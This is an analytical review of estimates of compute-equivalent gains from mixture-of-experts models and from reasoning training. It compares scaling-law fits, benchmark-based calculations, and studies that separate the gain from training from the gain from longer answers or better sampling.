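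The higher estimate comes from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They fitted one formula to MoE models with 64 times as many expert parameters as any one token uses, and another to dense models:

- MoE: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147
- Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and G is the granularity, which this paper defines so that the same expert has twice the value it has in Tian and colleagues' formula. In one of the paper's examples, an MoE with a billion active parameters trains on 29 billion tokens, uses 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP and reaches a loss of 2.49. According to the dense formula, the dense model that reaches that loss with the least compute has about 3.7 billion parameters and trains on 160 billion tokens. It uses 3.6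 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 19 times as much as the MoE, so the gain is about 19.

The largest dense model that Krajewski and colleagues trained had 85 million parameters, so this answer relies on a dense model more than 40 times as large. Every dense run also used at least 190 tokens per parameter, far more than a compute-efficient dense model would. The whole comparison therefore depends on a best dense model at each budget that comes from the formula, not from their training runs.

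The paper puts the gain above 40 for budgets beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. For its largest example, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the published constants give 28 with the paper's printed MoE loss and 34 with the loss calculated from the formula. Rounding in the constants could explain the difference, but the estimate is only a rough guide because it changes this much with the last printed digit.

| | Krajewski and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
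|---|---|---|
| Largest runs behind the formula | about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Learning rate | same maximum for every run | fitted to each budget |
| Activation ratio | 1/64 | 3.1% (about 1/32) |
| Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | 20 | 4.6 |
| Gain at 10²⁵ FLOP | more than 40 | about 15, if the formula still holds |

Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in granularity, tuning and sparsity. Sparsity can explain only a little of it, because setting the activation ratio to 1/64 in their formula raises the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP from 4.6 to 5.5. Tuning is a more likely cause. Krajewski and colleagues set the maximum learning rate to 0.0002 throughout, while Tian and colleagues' rule for MoE models recommends about 0.0014 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, with a similar batch size. If the low rate hurt the performance of the dense models more than that of the MoEs, it inflated Krajewski and colleagues' estimate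 of the gain. The lower estimate is better supported, because it rests on larger runs, separate tuning for each kind of model, and a test outside the fitted range.

The same formula partly explains the figure of 2. For an MoE that uses a quarter of its experts for each token and has a granularity of 2, it gives a gain of 1.7 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.1 at 10²². A gain of about 2 is therefore reasonable for less sparse MoEs. Gundlach and colleagues' study stops at 2023, and they acknowledge that developers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts. For the sparser K2-Horizon model in the table above, the formula gives a gain of about 10, but this is an extrapolation to about 7,000 times the compute of the largest runs used to fit it.

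The MoE gain grows with compute in both papers, but slowly, although Forethought calls it "strongly scale-dependent". Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26 in Tian and colleagues' formula, and by about 1.15 between Krajewski and colleagues' two headline figures. For the Transformer, the extrapolated curves imply a factor of 1.9 or 2.4. Even this slow growth is uncertain. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law, not the exponents, in which case the gain would be nearly the same at every scale.

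### Equal parameters and equal data

These formulas let an MoE have far more parameters than the dense model it is compared with. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) instead compared MoE and dense models with the same total number of parameters. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion total parameters each, and more than 50 with about 7 billion, and varied the share of parameters that were active.

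At 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, MoEs with roughly 15% to 48% of their parameters active beat the dense model, and the one with 20% active did best. Its loss was 0.0064 bits per character lower than that of the dense model with equal compute, and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model with 1.8 times as much. It therefore closed 57% of the gap in loss between the two dense models. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, the gain is equivalent to multiplying the dense model's compute by 1.8^0.57, or about 1.4.

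This is one of the five studies behind Gundlach and colleagues' ceiling of 2, but it measures something narrower than the other estimates do. An MoE is useful mainly because it adds parameters without adding compute per token. In this study the MoE could not add any parameters, so it had only about 400 million active parameters, compared with the dense model's 2 billion. Surprisingly, it still outperformed the dense model.

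The gain also looks larger on benchmarks than on loss. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the best MoE outscored a dense model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks in one comparison, although the MoE used 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and the dense model used 5.5 × 10²¹.

An MoE needs more training data than a dense model with the same number of parameters and the same compute. The best 2-billion-parameter MoE used less compute per token, so it needed 4.6 times as much text to use up the same total. MoEs also do best with more text when their size is free to vary. By Tian and colleagues' allocation rules, the best dense model at 10²² FLOP trains on about 180 billion tokens and the best MoE on about 320 billion.

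Li and colleagues therefore ran a third comparison, in which the MoEs trained on no more text than the dense models, repeating it several times. The best MoE still had a lower validation loss than a dense model with the same parameters, compute and data. But the 7-billion-parameter MoE's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about what random guessing would give. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports more generally that MoE models overfit to repeated data more than dense ones do, so part of the gain depends on a supply of fresh text.

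Differences in how much data models need also explain some early doubts about MoE. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues inserted MoE layers between LSTM layers in a language model. The Switch Transformer later simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert, and reached comparable quality with much less compute. But in 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues predicted that the advantage would disappear in very large models. They had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which Krajewski and colleagues argue was too few for the largest models, and for the MoEs in particular.

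When there is enough training data, giving both models the same amount puts the MoE at less of a disadvantage. *K2-Horizon* includes a dense model with 32.2 billion parameters and an MoE with 36.2 billion, of which 4.7 billion are active, not counting embedding parameters. Both were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The MoE matched the dense model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, using about one-seventh of the training compute. Because the MoE scored slightly lower on some benchmarks, the compute gain is somewhat below 7x, and part of it may come from new attention components in the MoE.

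That is still far above the 1.4 that Li and colleagues' results imply, although the MoE and dense models had nearly equal total parameters in both comparisons. A likely reason is that the dense K2-Horizon model trained for longer, on nearly 700 tokens per parameter, while Li and colleagues' dense model with equal compute trained on fewer than 40. The longer a dense model of fixed size trains, the less each further token improves it, so outperforming an MoE of the same size takes a lot of extra compute.

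Most early formulas leave out at least one quantity that these comparisons vary. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier MoE scaling laws and fits a new one. The new law includes total parameters, active parameters, data and granularity, while none of the earlier five includes all four.

### Very sparse models, running time and memory

If training FLOP is the only limit, sparser models keep doing better. Tian and colleagues tested activation ratios down to 0.8% and found the lowest loss at the lowest ratio for every compute budget. Sarkar and colleagues found the same in 2026 in models with up to 79 billion total parameters and up to 98.5% of parameters inactive per token. But the improvements shrink, and in Tian and colleagues' formula the gain at 10²² FLOP cannot exceed about 14, however many experts a model has.

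Sparser models use hardware less efficiently, though. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that with more experts, the router computes more scores, the chips load more weights and exchange more data, and large matrix multiplications break up into small ones that run less efficiently. When each expert receives too few tokens at a time, using fewer FLOP no longer saves time.

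Sarkar and colleagues measured this effect by fixing the training time on a given cluster instead of the number of FLOP. They estimated how much useful computation each design could complete in five days on four servers with Nvidia B200 chips. The sparsest model was the best choice on a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, but it could not complete that much training in five days. Under the time limit, the best choice was a less sparse model, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's. On Krajewski and colleagues' MoE curve, lowering the loss by that much near this budget would take about 30% more compute. Training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed that designs rank differently when the budget is hardware time instead of FLOP.

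Comparing by running time can therefore shrink the MoE gain or reverse it. Li and colleagues included the dense model with nearly twice the compute partly because the MoE uses hardware less efficiently. If an MoE took twice as long per operation, the 1.4-fold gain at equal total parameters would become a loss, while a 7-fold gain would still make training 3.5 times as fast.

Mixture-of-Experts models also need more memory, both during and after training. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes. A dense model with the same compute per token would need about 53 gigabytes at the same precision.

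## How was the tenfold estimate for reasoning training made?

Ho and Berg based their estimate on benchmark scores that Epoch AI had collected for commercial models, and on estimates of how much compute the developers had used to train them. They did not train any models themselves. Reasoning training begins with an existing model, and outsiders often have to guess which one, so the tenfold figure depends on guesses about how OpenAI and Anthropic built their products. It also depends on a curve fitted to a small number of points.

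The first rounds of reasoning training were cheap. A 2025 Epoch AI newsletter cites an estimate of about $1 million for the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 model, at a time when leading developers often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. Ho and Berg think reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the training compute of the models they studied, so they could treat nearly all of the improvement in scores as an algorithmic gain.

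### Turning a score into compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit a sigmoid to their benchmark scores and pre-training compute. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off near the maximum score.
2. Pair a reasoning model with the model it was probably built from, called its starting model here.
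3. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that amount by the starting model's training compute. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

A simple sigmoid of this kind is

S/(1 − S) = (C/C₅₀)^k.

S is the share of questions answered correctly, C is training compute, C₅₀ is the compute at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets the steepness. The left-hand side is the odds of a correct answer. Solving for compute gives

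C = C₅₀ · (S/(1 − S))^(1/k).

As an invented example, suppose that C₅₀ is 10²⁵ FLOP and k is 0.477, so each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds. The starting model used 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 50%, so its odds are 1. After reasoning training it scores 75%, so its odds are 3. The curve reaches 75% at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times the compute the starting model used, so the gain is 10.

The table repeats the calculation for higher scores. The last column gives the result if the measured score is off by two percentage points in either direction.

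| Reasoning model's score | Compute at which the curve reaches it (FLOP) | Gain | Gain with a two-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10²⁶ | 10 | 8 to 13 |
| 90% | 10²⁷ | 100 | 65 to 167 |
| 95% | 4.8 × 10²⁷ | about 480 | 226 to 1,459 |

Errors of this size are common. On a test with 200 questions, chance alone produces a standard error of about 3 points at a score of 75% and 1.5 points at 95%. A two-point error changes the estimated gain by about a quarter at 75% but can triple or halve it at 95%, and a perfect score would imply infinite compute.

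The steepness of the curve matters at least as much, because it enters the formula as an exponent. If a tenfold increase in compute only doubled the odds, the same rise from 50% to 75% would give a gain of 38 instead of 10. If it quadrupled the odds, the gain would be about 6. On a benchmark where extra pre-training barely helps, and a tenfold increase raises the odds by only half, the gain would be about 510.

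The last step divides by the starting model's actual compute, even if the model's score is off the curve. Suppose the starting model had scored 60% because of better training data. On the curve, that score corresponds to 2.3 times the compute the model used. The calculation would still give a gain of 10, although reasoning training would have contributed a factor of only 4.3.

### Results for the GPT and Claude models

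Ho and Berg estimate a gain of about 9 for o1-high over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. "High" refers to the amount of reasoning the model does. They repeated the calculation on MATH level 5, a set of hard problems from high-school competitions, and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition. They chose these three benchmarks because these had the most data. They also compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1-medium and o3-high.

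For Anthropic's models, they compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They included the newer model without "extended thinking" and with three different limits on its reasoning length. The gains were equivalent to using between 1 time (no improvement) and 100 times as much compute, with a central estimate of about 10 times. The results for the OpenAI models were broadly similar.

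A larger rise in score does not always mean a larger compute-equivalent gain. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford analysed the same data for the same pair of Claude models and found total improvements of 24 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, 34 on MATH level 5 and 49 on Mock AIME. Yet Ho and Berg found that the Claude models' compute-equivalent gain was larger on MATH than on Mock AIME, while the OpenAI models' gain was larger on Mock AIME. A smaller rise can be equivalent to more compute if it brings the model closer to a perfect score, or if the model family's scores on that test improve slowly with scale.

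At its longest reasoning limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. These estimates combine the effects of the training and of longer answers, so higher limits tended to produce larger gains.

### Where reasoning helped and where it didn't

To see how widely reasoning helps, Ho and Berg compared average scores on all the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for both models in such a pair. They did not convert these scores into compute. The reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others.

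Reasoning training brought little benefit on GeoBench, which involves guessing where someone took a photograph, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI also reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and text editing when it compared o1-preview with GPT-4o. Ho and Berg suggest that developers can train models more easily on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that developers have put a great deal of effort into mathematics. Weak image understanding may also have limited the GeoBench scores.

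These explanations have exceptions. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, another benchmark that uses images. On AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers, several reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.5, a model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute. Ho and Berg think their explanations are roughly right but still find it hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark.

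The 10% figure probably understates how many real tasks see no benefit. As Ho and Berg acknowledge, benchmarks tend to consist of well-defined questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning training best. The tenfold estimate is based on an even narrower selection of three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in science.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, compares recent models at different reasoning settings. Moving from the medium to the high setting raised estimated ability by 0.26 units in logical reasoning and 0.22 in quantitative reasoning, but only 0.12 to 0.13 in world knowledge and spatial tasks. These gains come from longer thinking in models that have already had reasoning training, so they don't measure how much the training itself contributed.

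### How sound are the assumptions?

Ho and Berg call GPT-4o and o3 probably their most speculative pair, because OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1. If so, the calculation would credit reasoning training with any advantage GPT-4.1 has over GPT-4o, and would also divide by the wrong model's compute. They kept the pair because they considered GPT-4o a plausible starting model. Their evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is that Anthropic described 3.7, when used without extended thinking, as an "upgraded version" of 3.5. But an upgrade could also include better data or other training changes, and the calculation would credit those gains to reasoning training too.

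Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from, raises a different difficulty. DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the output of an earlier version of R1, built on DeepSeek-V2.5, so V3 had already learned something from a reasoning model. R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning, which may not count as reasoning training. Ho and Berg therefore thought that a gain for this pair would be hard to interpret even if they could calculate one. In the 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI suspects something similar of xAI's Grok 3, because its non-reasoning version performs well on a mathematics competition. If many non-reasoning models have learned from reasoning models, comparisons between the two will understate what reasoning training contributed.

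The lack of data affects every pair. Ho and Berg did not have enough models to fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. They had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models, and Meta's Llama family had no clear reasoning model. This left two families, and curves with a wide range of slopes can fit only a few points. In the invented example, the gain is 38 if each tenfold increase in compute doubles the odds, and 6 if it quadruples them. Choosing between these gains would require enough data to rule out one of the slopes.

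Contamination is another problem. If test questions or close copies appear in a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. Ho and Berg warn that this may have affected their data. The estimated gain would be too large if the reasoning model was contaminated, and too small if the largest non-reasoning models were, because the curve would then look too steep.

The fit also attributes all of the improvement in later GPT models to compute, although they had better pre-training methods and data too. This makes the curve too steep, so Ho and Berg think they may have underestimated the reasoning gain. Suppose that, in the invented example, each tenfold increase in compute came with better methods worth another factor of 3 in compute. Tripling the odds with unchanged methods would then take 30 times the compute, and the gain would be 30 instead of 10. But the estimate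 would be too high if the starting model scored above the curve or the upgrade included more than reasoning training, so the overall direction of the error is unclear.

Ho and Berg's warning about a shortage of training text matters only for the largest gains. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, less than the 22 trillion used for some of the K2-Horizon models. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion. If the starting model used 10²⁵ FLOP, developers could therefore carry out the run that corresponds to a tenfold gain, but may not be able to carry out the one for a hundredfold gain. They could add synthetic text, but Ho and Berg think this would probably change how performance improves with compute, in which case the fitted curve would no longer apply.

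Ho and Berg accept most of these criticisms and raise many themselves. They call the estimates "highly uncertain" but still consider them fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks. That is reasonable, because the score improvements are large and appear in two companies' models after little extra training compute. The tenfold figure is much less certain, because it depends on which models are paired and on the shape of the curve.

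### Estimates for earlier post-training methods

The closest precedent is a December 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, published nine months before o1. It covers methods such as giving a model a web browser, asking it to work step by step, and choosing the best of many answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* summarises the gain from a single method as usually between 5-fold and 30-fold. Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate is within that range.

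Davidson and colleagues also searched published papers rather than running experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with the new method outperformed a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's is then a lower bound on the gain. For example, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, prompted to reason step by step, did better on school mathematics problems than the 540-billion-parameter version without that prompt. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one had used about 9 times as much compute.

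Where such a comparison was not possible, they estimated how scores rose with compute and calculated the gain from that. In one case, about 200 times more pre-training compute raised a mathematics score by 20 percentage points, and a better way of training the program that checks the model's solutions raised it by 8 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the better training was equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. Ho and Berg did the same kind of calculation with a sigmoid instead of a straight line.

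The calculation can go badly wrong when the line is nearly flat. Google's Minerva was a PaLM model trained further on carefully cleaned scientific text. On the MATH benchmark, the straight-line fit gave a 1,700-fold gain for this extra training, and a 1.2-million-fold gain when Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one. On GSM8K, an easier mathematics test, the corresponding gains were fivefold and sixfold. Davidson and colleagues considered some of the estimates implausibly high and blamed the straight-line model. For MATH, they preferred to compare the models directly. An 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which implies a gain of more than 67-fold from the extra training alone.

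The choice of data can matter just as much. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate of the gain from step-by-step prompting, using Anthropic's models. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the gain was between 1.2 and 2, far below the earlier estimate of 9. Most of these benchmarks involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation than the earlier ones. The largest PaLM model had also trained on too little text for its size, so its extra compute improved it less than it should have, which inflated the first estimate. On the eighth benchmark, the larger Anthropic model did worse than the smaller one, so no meaningful gain could be calculated.

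The usual range of 5 to 30 also reflects some selection. When a benchmark offered several valid comparisons, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the one with the highest gain. They also suspected that researchers tend to publish results on tests that favour their own methods. Many of the gains were limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator, had a gain of more than 20 on some tests but no significant gain in translation. Ho and Berg argue that reasoning training differs from many earlier methods mainly in how broadly it helps, and their survey of benchmarks gives this some support.

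The two sets of estimates also use different reference models. Davidson and colleagues often compared a new method with a model that had little post-training, while GPT-4o already included years of post-training advances. A further tenfold gain over GPT-4o is therefore more impressive than the same gain over a plain pre-trained model, particularly if, as Davidson and colleagues suspect, each additional method helps less on the same task.

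### A test with known starting models

Researchers can avoid guessing about pairs by training small models themselves. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a large Qwen model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They then fine-tuned two copies of each smaller model (0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters), one on the answers with reasoning and the other on the answers without it. This technique, called distillation, teaches a model to imitate reasoning, whereas o1 also learned through reinforcement learning.

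On open-ended mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning scored 55.4%, slightly above the 53.6% of the 14-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers. If both saw the same amount of text in pre-training, the lower-bound method gives a gain of at least 4.7. On general multiple-choice questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 75.6% with reasoning and 72.0% without it, but the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.1%, so the gain was less than 2.3. For the smallest model, reasoning lowered the multiple-choice score from 49.6% to 43.5%, so the gain was below 1.

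Boizard and colleagues instead compared models by the compute used for fine-tuning. Examples with reasoning are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary ones, so they take more compute to train on. For the same fine-tuning compute, training a larger model on ordinary answers usually worked better. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way used one-fifth of the fine-tuning compute to match a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model. This does not contradict the gain of 4.7, because Ho and Berg's measure is based on pre-training compute, which is far larger and is left out of this comparison.

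### No re-estimate for 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a new compute-equivalent gain for reasoning training based on 2026 models. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, includes newer studies of related questions but no update of Ho and Berg's estimate. In February 2026, Epoch AI still listed their figure of roughly 10 in a table of software progress estimates.

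The closest newer study is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It examines four measures of ability over time and finds that progress sped up on three of them. On those three, the data fit best with one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

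These results support the view that something important changed when reasoning models appeared, but they describe progress per year and can't be read as multiples of compute. They also don't isolate the effect of reasoning training because, as Epoch AI points out, developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the study has the same bias towards tasks with checkable answers as Ho and Berg's.

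Other studies compare recent models with their reasoning mode on and off. *ActuBench* (2026) did this for six pairs on difficult multiple-choice questions about actuarial work. Reasoning raised the score by about 3.5 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did 2 points worse. On the invented curve used earlier, a rise from 85% to 98% would equal about 90 times the compute, and a 3.5-point rise from 85% would equal about twice the compute. The real values could be very different, because they depend on how non-reasoning models improve with scale on this test. The comparison also misses part of the gain when one model offers both modes, because turning reasoning off does not undo the model's reasoning training.

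A better estimate would require training models with many combinations of pre-training and reinforcement-learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes such experiments as prohibitively expensive for frontier language models and studies models trained on chess instead. Outsiders who rely on released models are short of data because developers publish little about how much compute they use in post-training.

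That missing number matters more than it did in 2024. Until about September of that year, most language models used 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then began to scale up post-training. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* cites an xAI chart suggesting that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 used about as much compute as pre-training. Training such a model would take about twice the compute of pre-training alone. If it performed as well as a model with ten times its pre-training compute, the gain for the same total training compute would be about fivefold.

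## How much of the reasoning gain comes from training, and does it grow with scale?

The tenfold estimate for reasoning training, like the Transformer's gain, counts only training compute and leaves out the extra compute needed to generate longer answers. According to Ho and Berg, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. Turning extended thinking on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, making it 20 to 60 times as long as the older model's.

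A rough calculation shows when this extra compute matters. Suppose a developer can get the same improvement from either reasoning training or ten times as much pre-training compute. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took about 1.01 times the training compute of their starting models, and that their answers were up to about 30 times as long. Using ten times the pre-training compute would usually make both the model and its dataset about 3.2 times as large, so each token of an answer would take about 3.2 times as much compute.

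Let the original model's training take 1 unit of compute and all its answers together take u units. The totals are then

- with reasoning training: 1.01 + 30u
- with the larger pre-training run: 10 + 3.2u

The two are equal when u is about 0.34, so the larger pre-training run takes less compute overall if the original model would use more than about a third as much compute for answers as for training. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. The calculation is unfavorable to reasoning models, though, because it assumes that every answer is thirty times as long, and users can save long reasoning for the problems that need it.

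### Dividing the gain between training and longer answers

Ho and Berg split the gain between training and longer thinking by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two modes. They attribute to training the compute-equivalent gain that the model showed over Claude 3.5 Sonnet when extended thinking was off. They then divided the gain with extended thinking on by that figure, and attribute the result to longer thinking. The two parts were roughly equal. Because the parts multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 for each.

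This method uses the mode without extended thinking to isolate the effect of training. But that mode writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Ho and Berg acknowledge, so some of its advantage comes from longer answers.

Ord compared the models at the same answer length instead. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, using a logarithmic axis for tokens. He then drew a line through the points and extended it back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The gap at that length between the line and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

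| Benchmark | Total improvement (points) | From training at equal length | From longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Both analyses use the same data, and much of their disagreement comes from how they treat the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes with extended thinking off. On Mock AIME, the model's score rises by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, doubling or tripling the tokens would add 9 to 14 points. Ho and Berg's method attributes those points to training, along with the 4 points that remain when responses are of equal length, while Ord's method attributes only the 4 points to training.

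The units also differ, because Ho and Berg divide a multiple of compute while Ord divides percentage points. Ord's straight line cannot continue indefinitely, since scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. He argues that an S-shaped curve would change the shares but still give training the smaller share.

The two contributions also depend on each other, which is a harder problem. The table below shows the MATH level 5 results as improvements over Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its usual length.

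| | Usual length | Up to 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 0 | unknown |
| After reasoning training | +6 | +34 |

Ord assigns 28 of the 34 points to longer answers, although he also says that training taught the newer model to use such long chains of reasoning. How much credit training deserves depends on whether the older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would benefit from writing 30 times as much. If it would gain nothing, all 34 points depend on training, but if it could make good use of the extra compute, training deserves much less credit. Neither analysis can settle this, because nobody tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet while letting it write that much.

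Ord cites two estimates, from 2021 and 2023, that 1,000 times more test-time compute improves a model about as much as 100 times more training compute. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in test-time compute would be equivalent to about 10 times more training compute (30^(2/3) ≈ 10), which would account for the whole tenfold estimate. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one of the two studies is about board games and both predate reasoning models.

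### What the original model can do with more attempts

Experiments on small open models can fill in the missing entry, because researchers have both the original model and the trained one. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave both models the same prompts and let them attempt each problem many times. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. They tested models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

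The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed its scores on competition problems that it had not seen in training:

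| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ways to reason.

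A model can guess a numerical answer if it has enough attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They could judge six of the hardest competition problems that the original model solved, and found at least one sound solution to five of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

A more serious objection is that solving a problem once in 256 attempts is a weak kind of ability. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate from 1% to 50% would show little gain by this measure, even though it makes the model far more useful. Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones.

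The results also leave out fine-tuning on worked examples, the other part of o1's reasoning training. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 beat its original version at every number of attempts. Learning from a stronger model can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves, even if reinforcement learning alone did not in these experiments. Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer reinforcement learning would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 study, argues that it does.

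### Can better sampling replace training?

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) looked for a way to get a good answer from the original model without knowing which attempts are correct. Their method, power sampling, favours complete answers to which the model assigns a high probability. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually the fourth, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

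Suppose a model can give three answers. The first begins with the word A and has a probability of 40%. The other two begin with B and have a probability of 30% each. Power sampling raises the first answer's probability to 61% and lowers the others to 19% each. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, applies the power to one token at a time. Since B has a 60% chance of being the first word, applying the same power this way would raise that chance to 84%, and the probability of the first answer, the most likely of the three, would fall to 16%.

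Nobody can compute these probabilities over all possible answers, so the method approximates them. It writes a block of text, picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns it. It repeats the last three steps ten times per block.

Karan and Du compared the results with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against one another. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, they found:

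| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's improvement on MATH500 and did better than GRPO on programming. But lowering the temperature alone, which takes no extra compute, recovered 67% of the MATH500 improvement. Any comparison with the original model at its default temperature will therefore overstate what training added.

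The GRPO model's answers averaged 671 tokens, only slightly more than the original model's 600, so nearly all the improvement came without longer answers. Ord found that most of Claude's improvement came from longer answers. The GRPO experiment used much less training and easier problems, but the share of improvement due to longer answers evidently varies between applications of reinforcement learning.

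Power sampling shifts computation from training to answering. Karan and Du estimate that it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer requires. Later methods are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 12.6 times.

On harder problems, the method has done much worse. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on MATH-500 and on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three pairs of models. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain, and more answers ended in repetition or without a final result.

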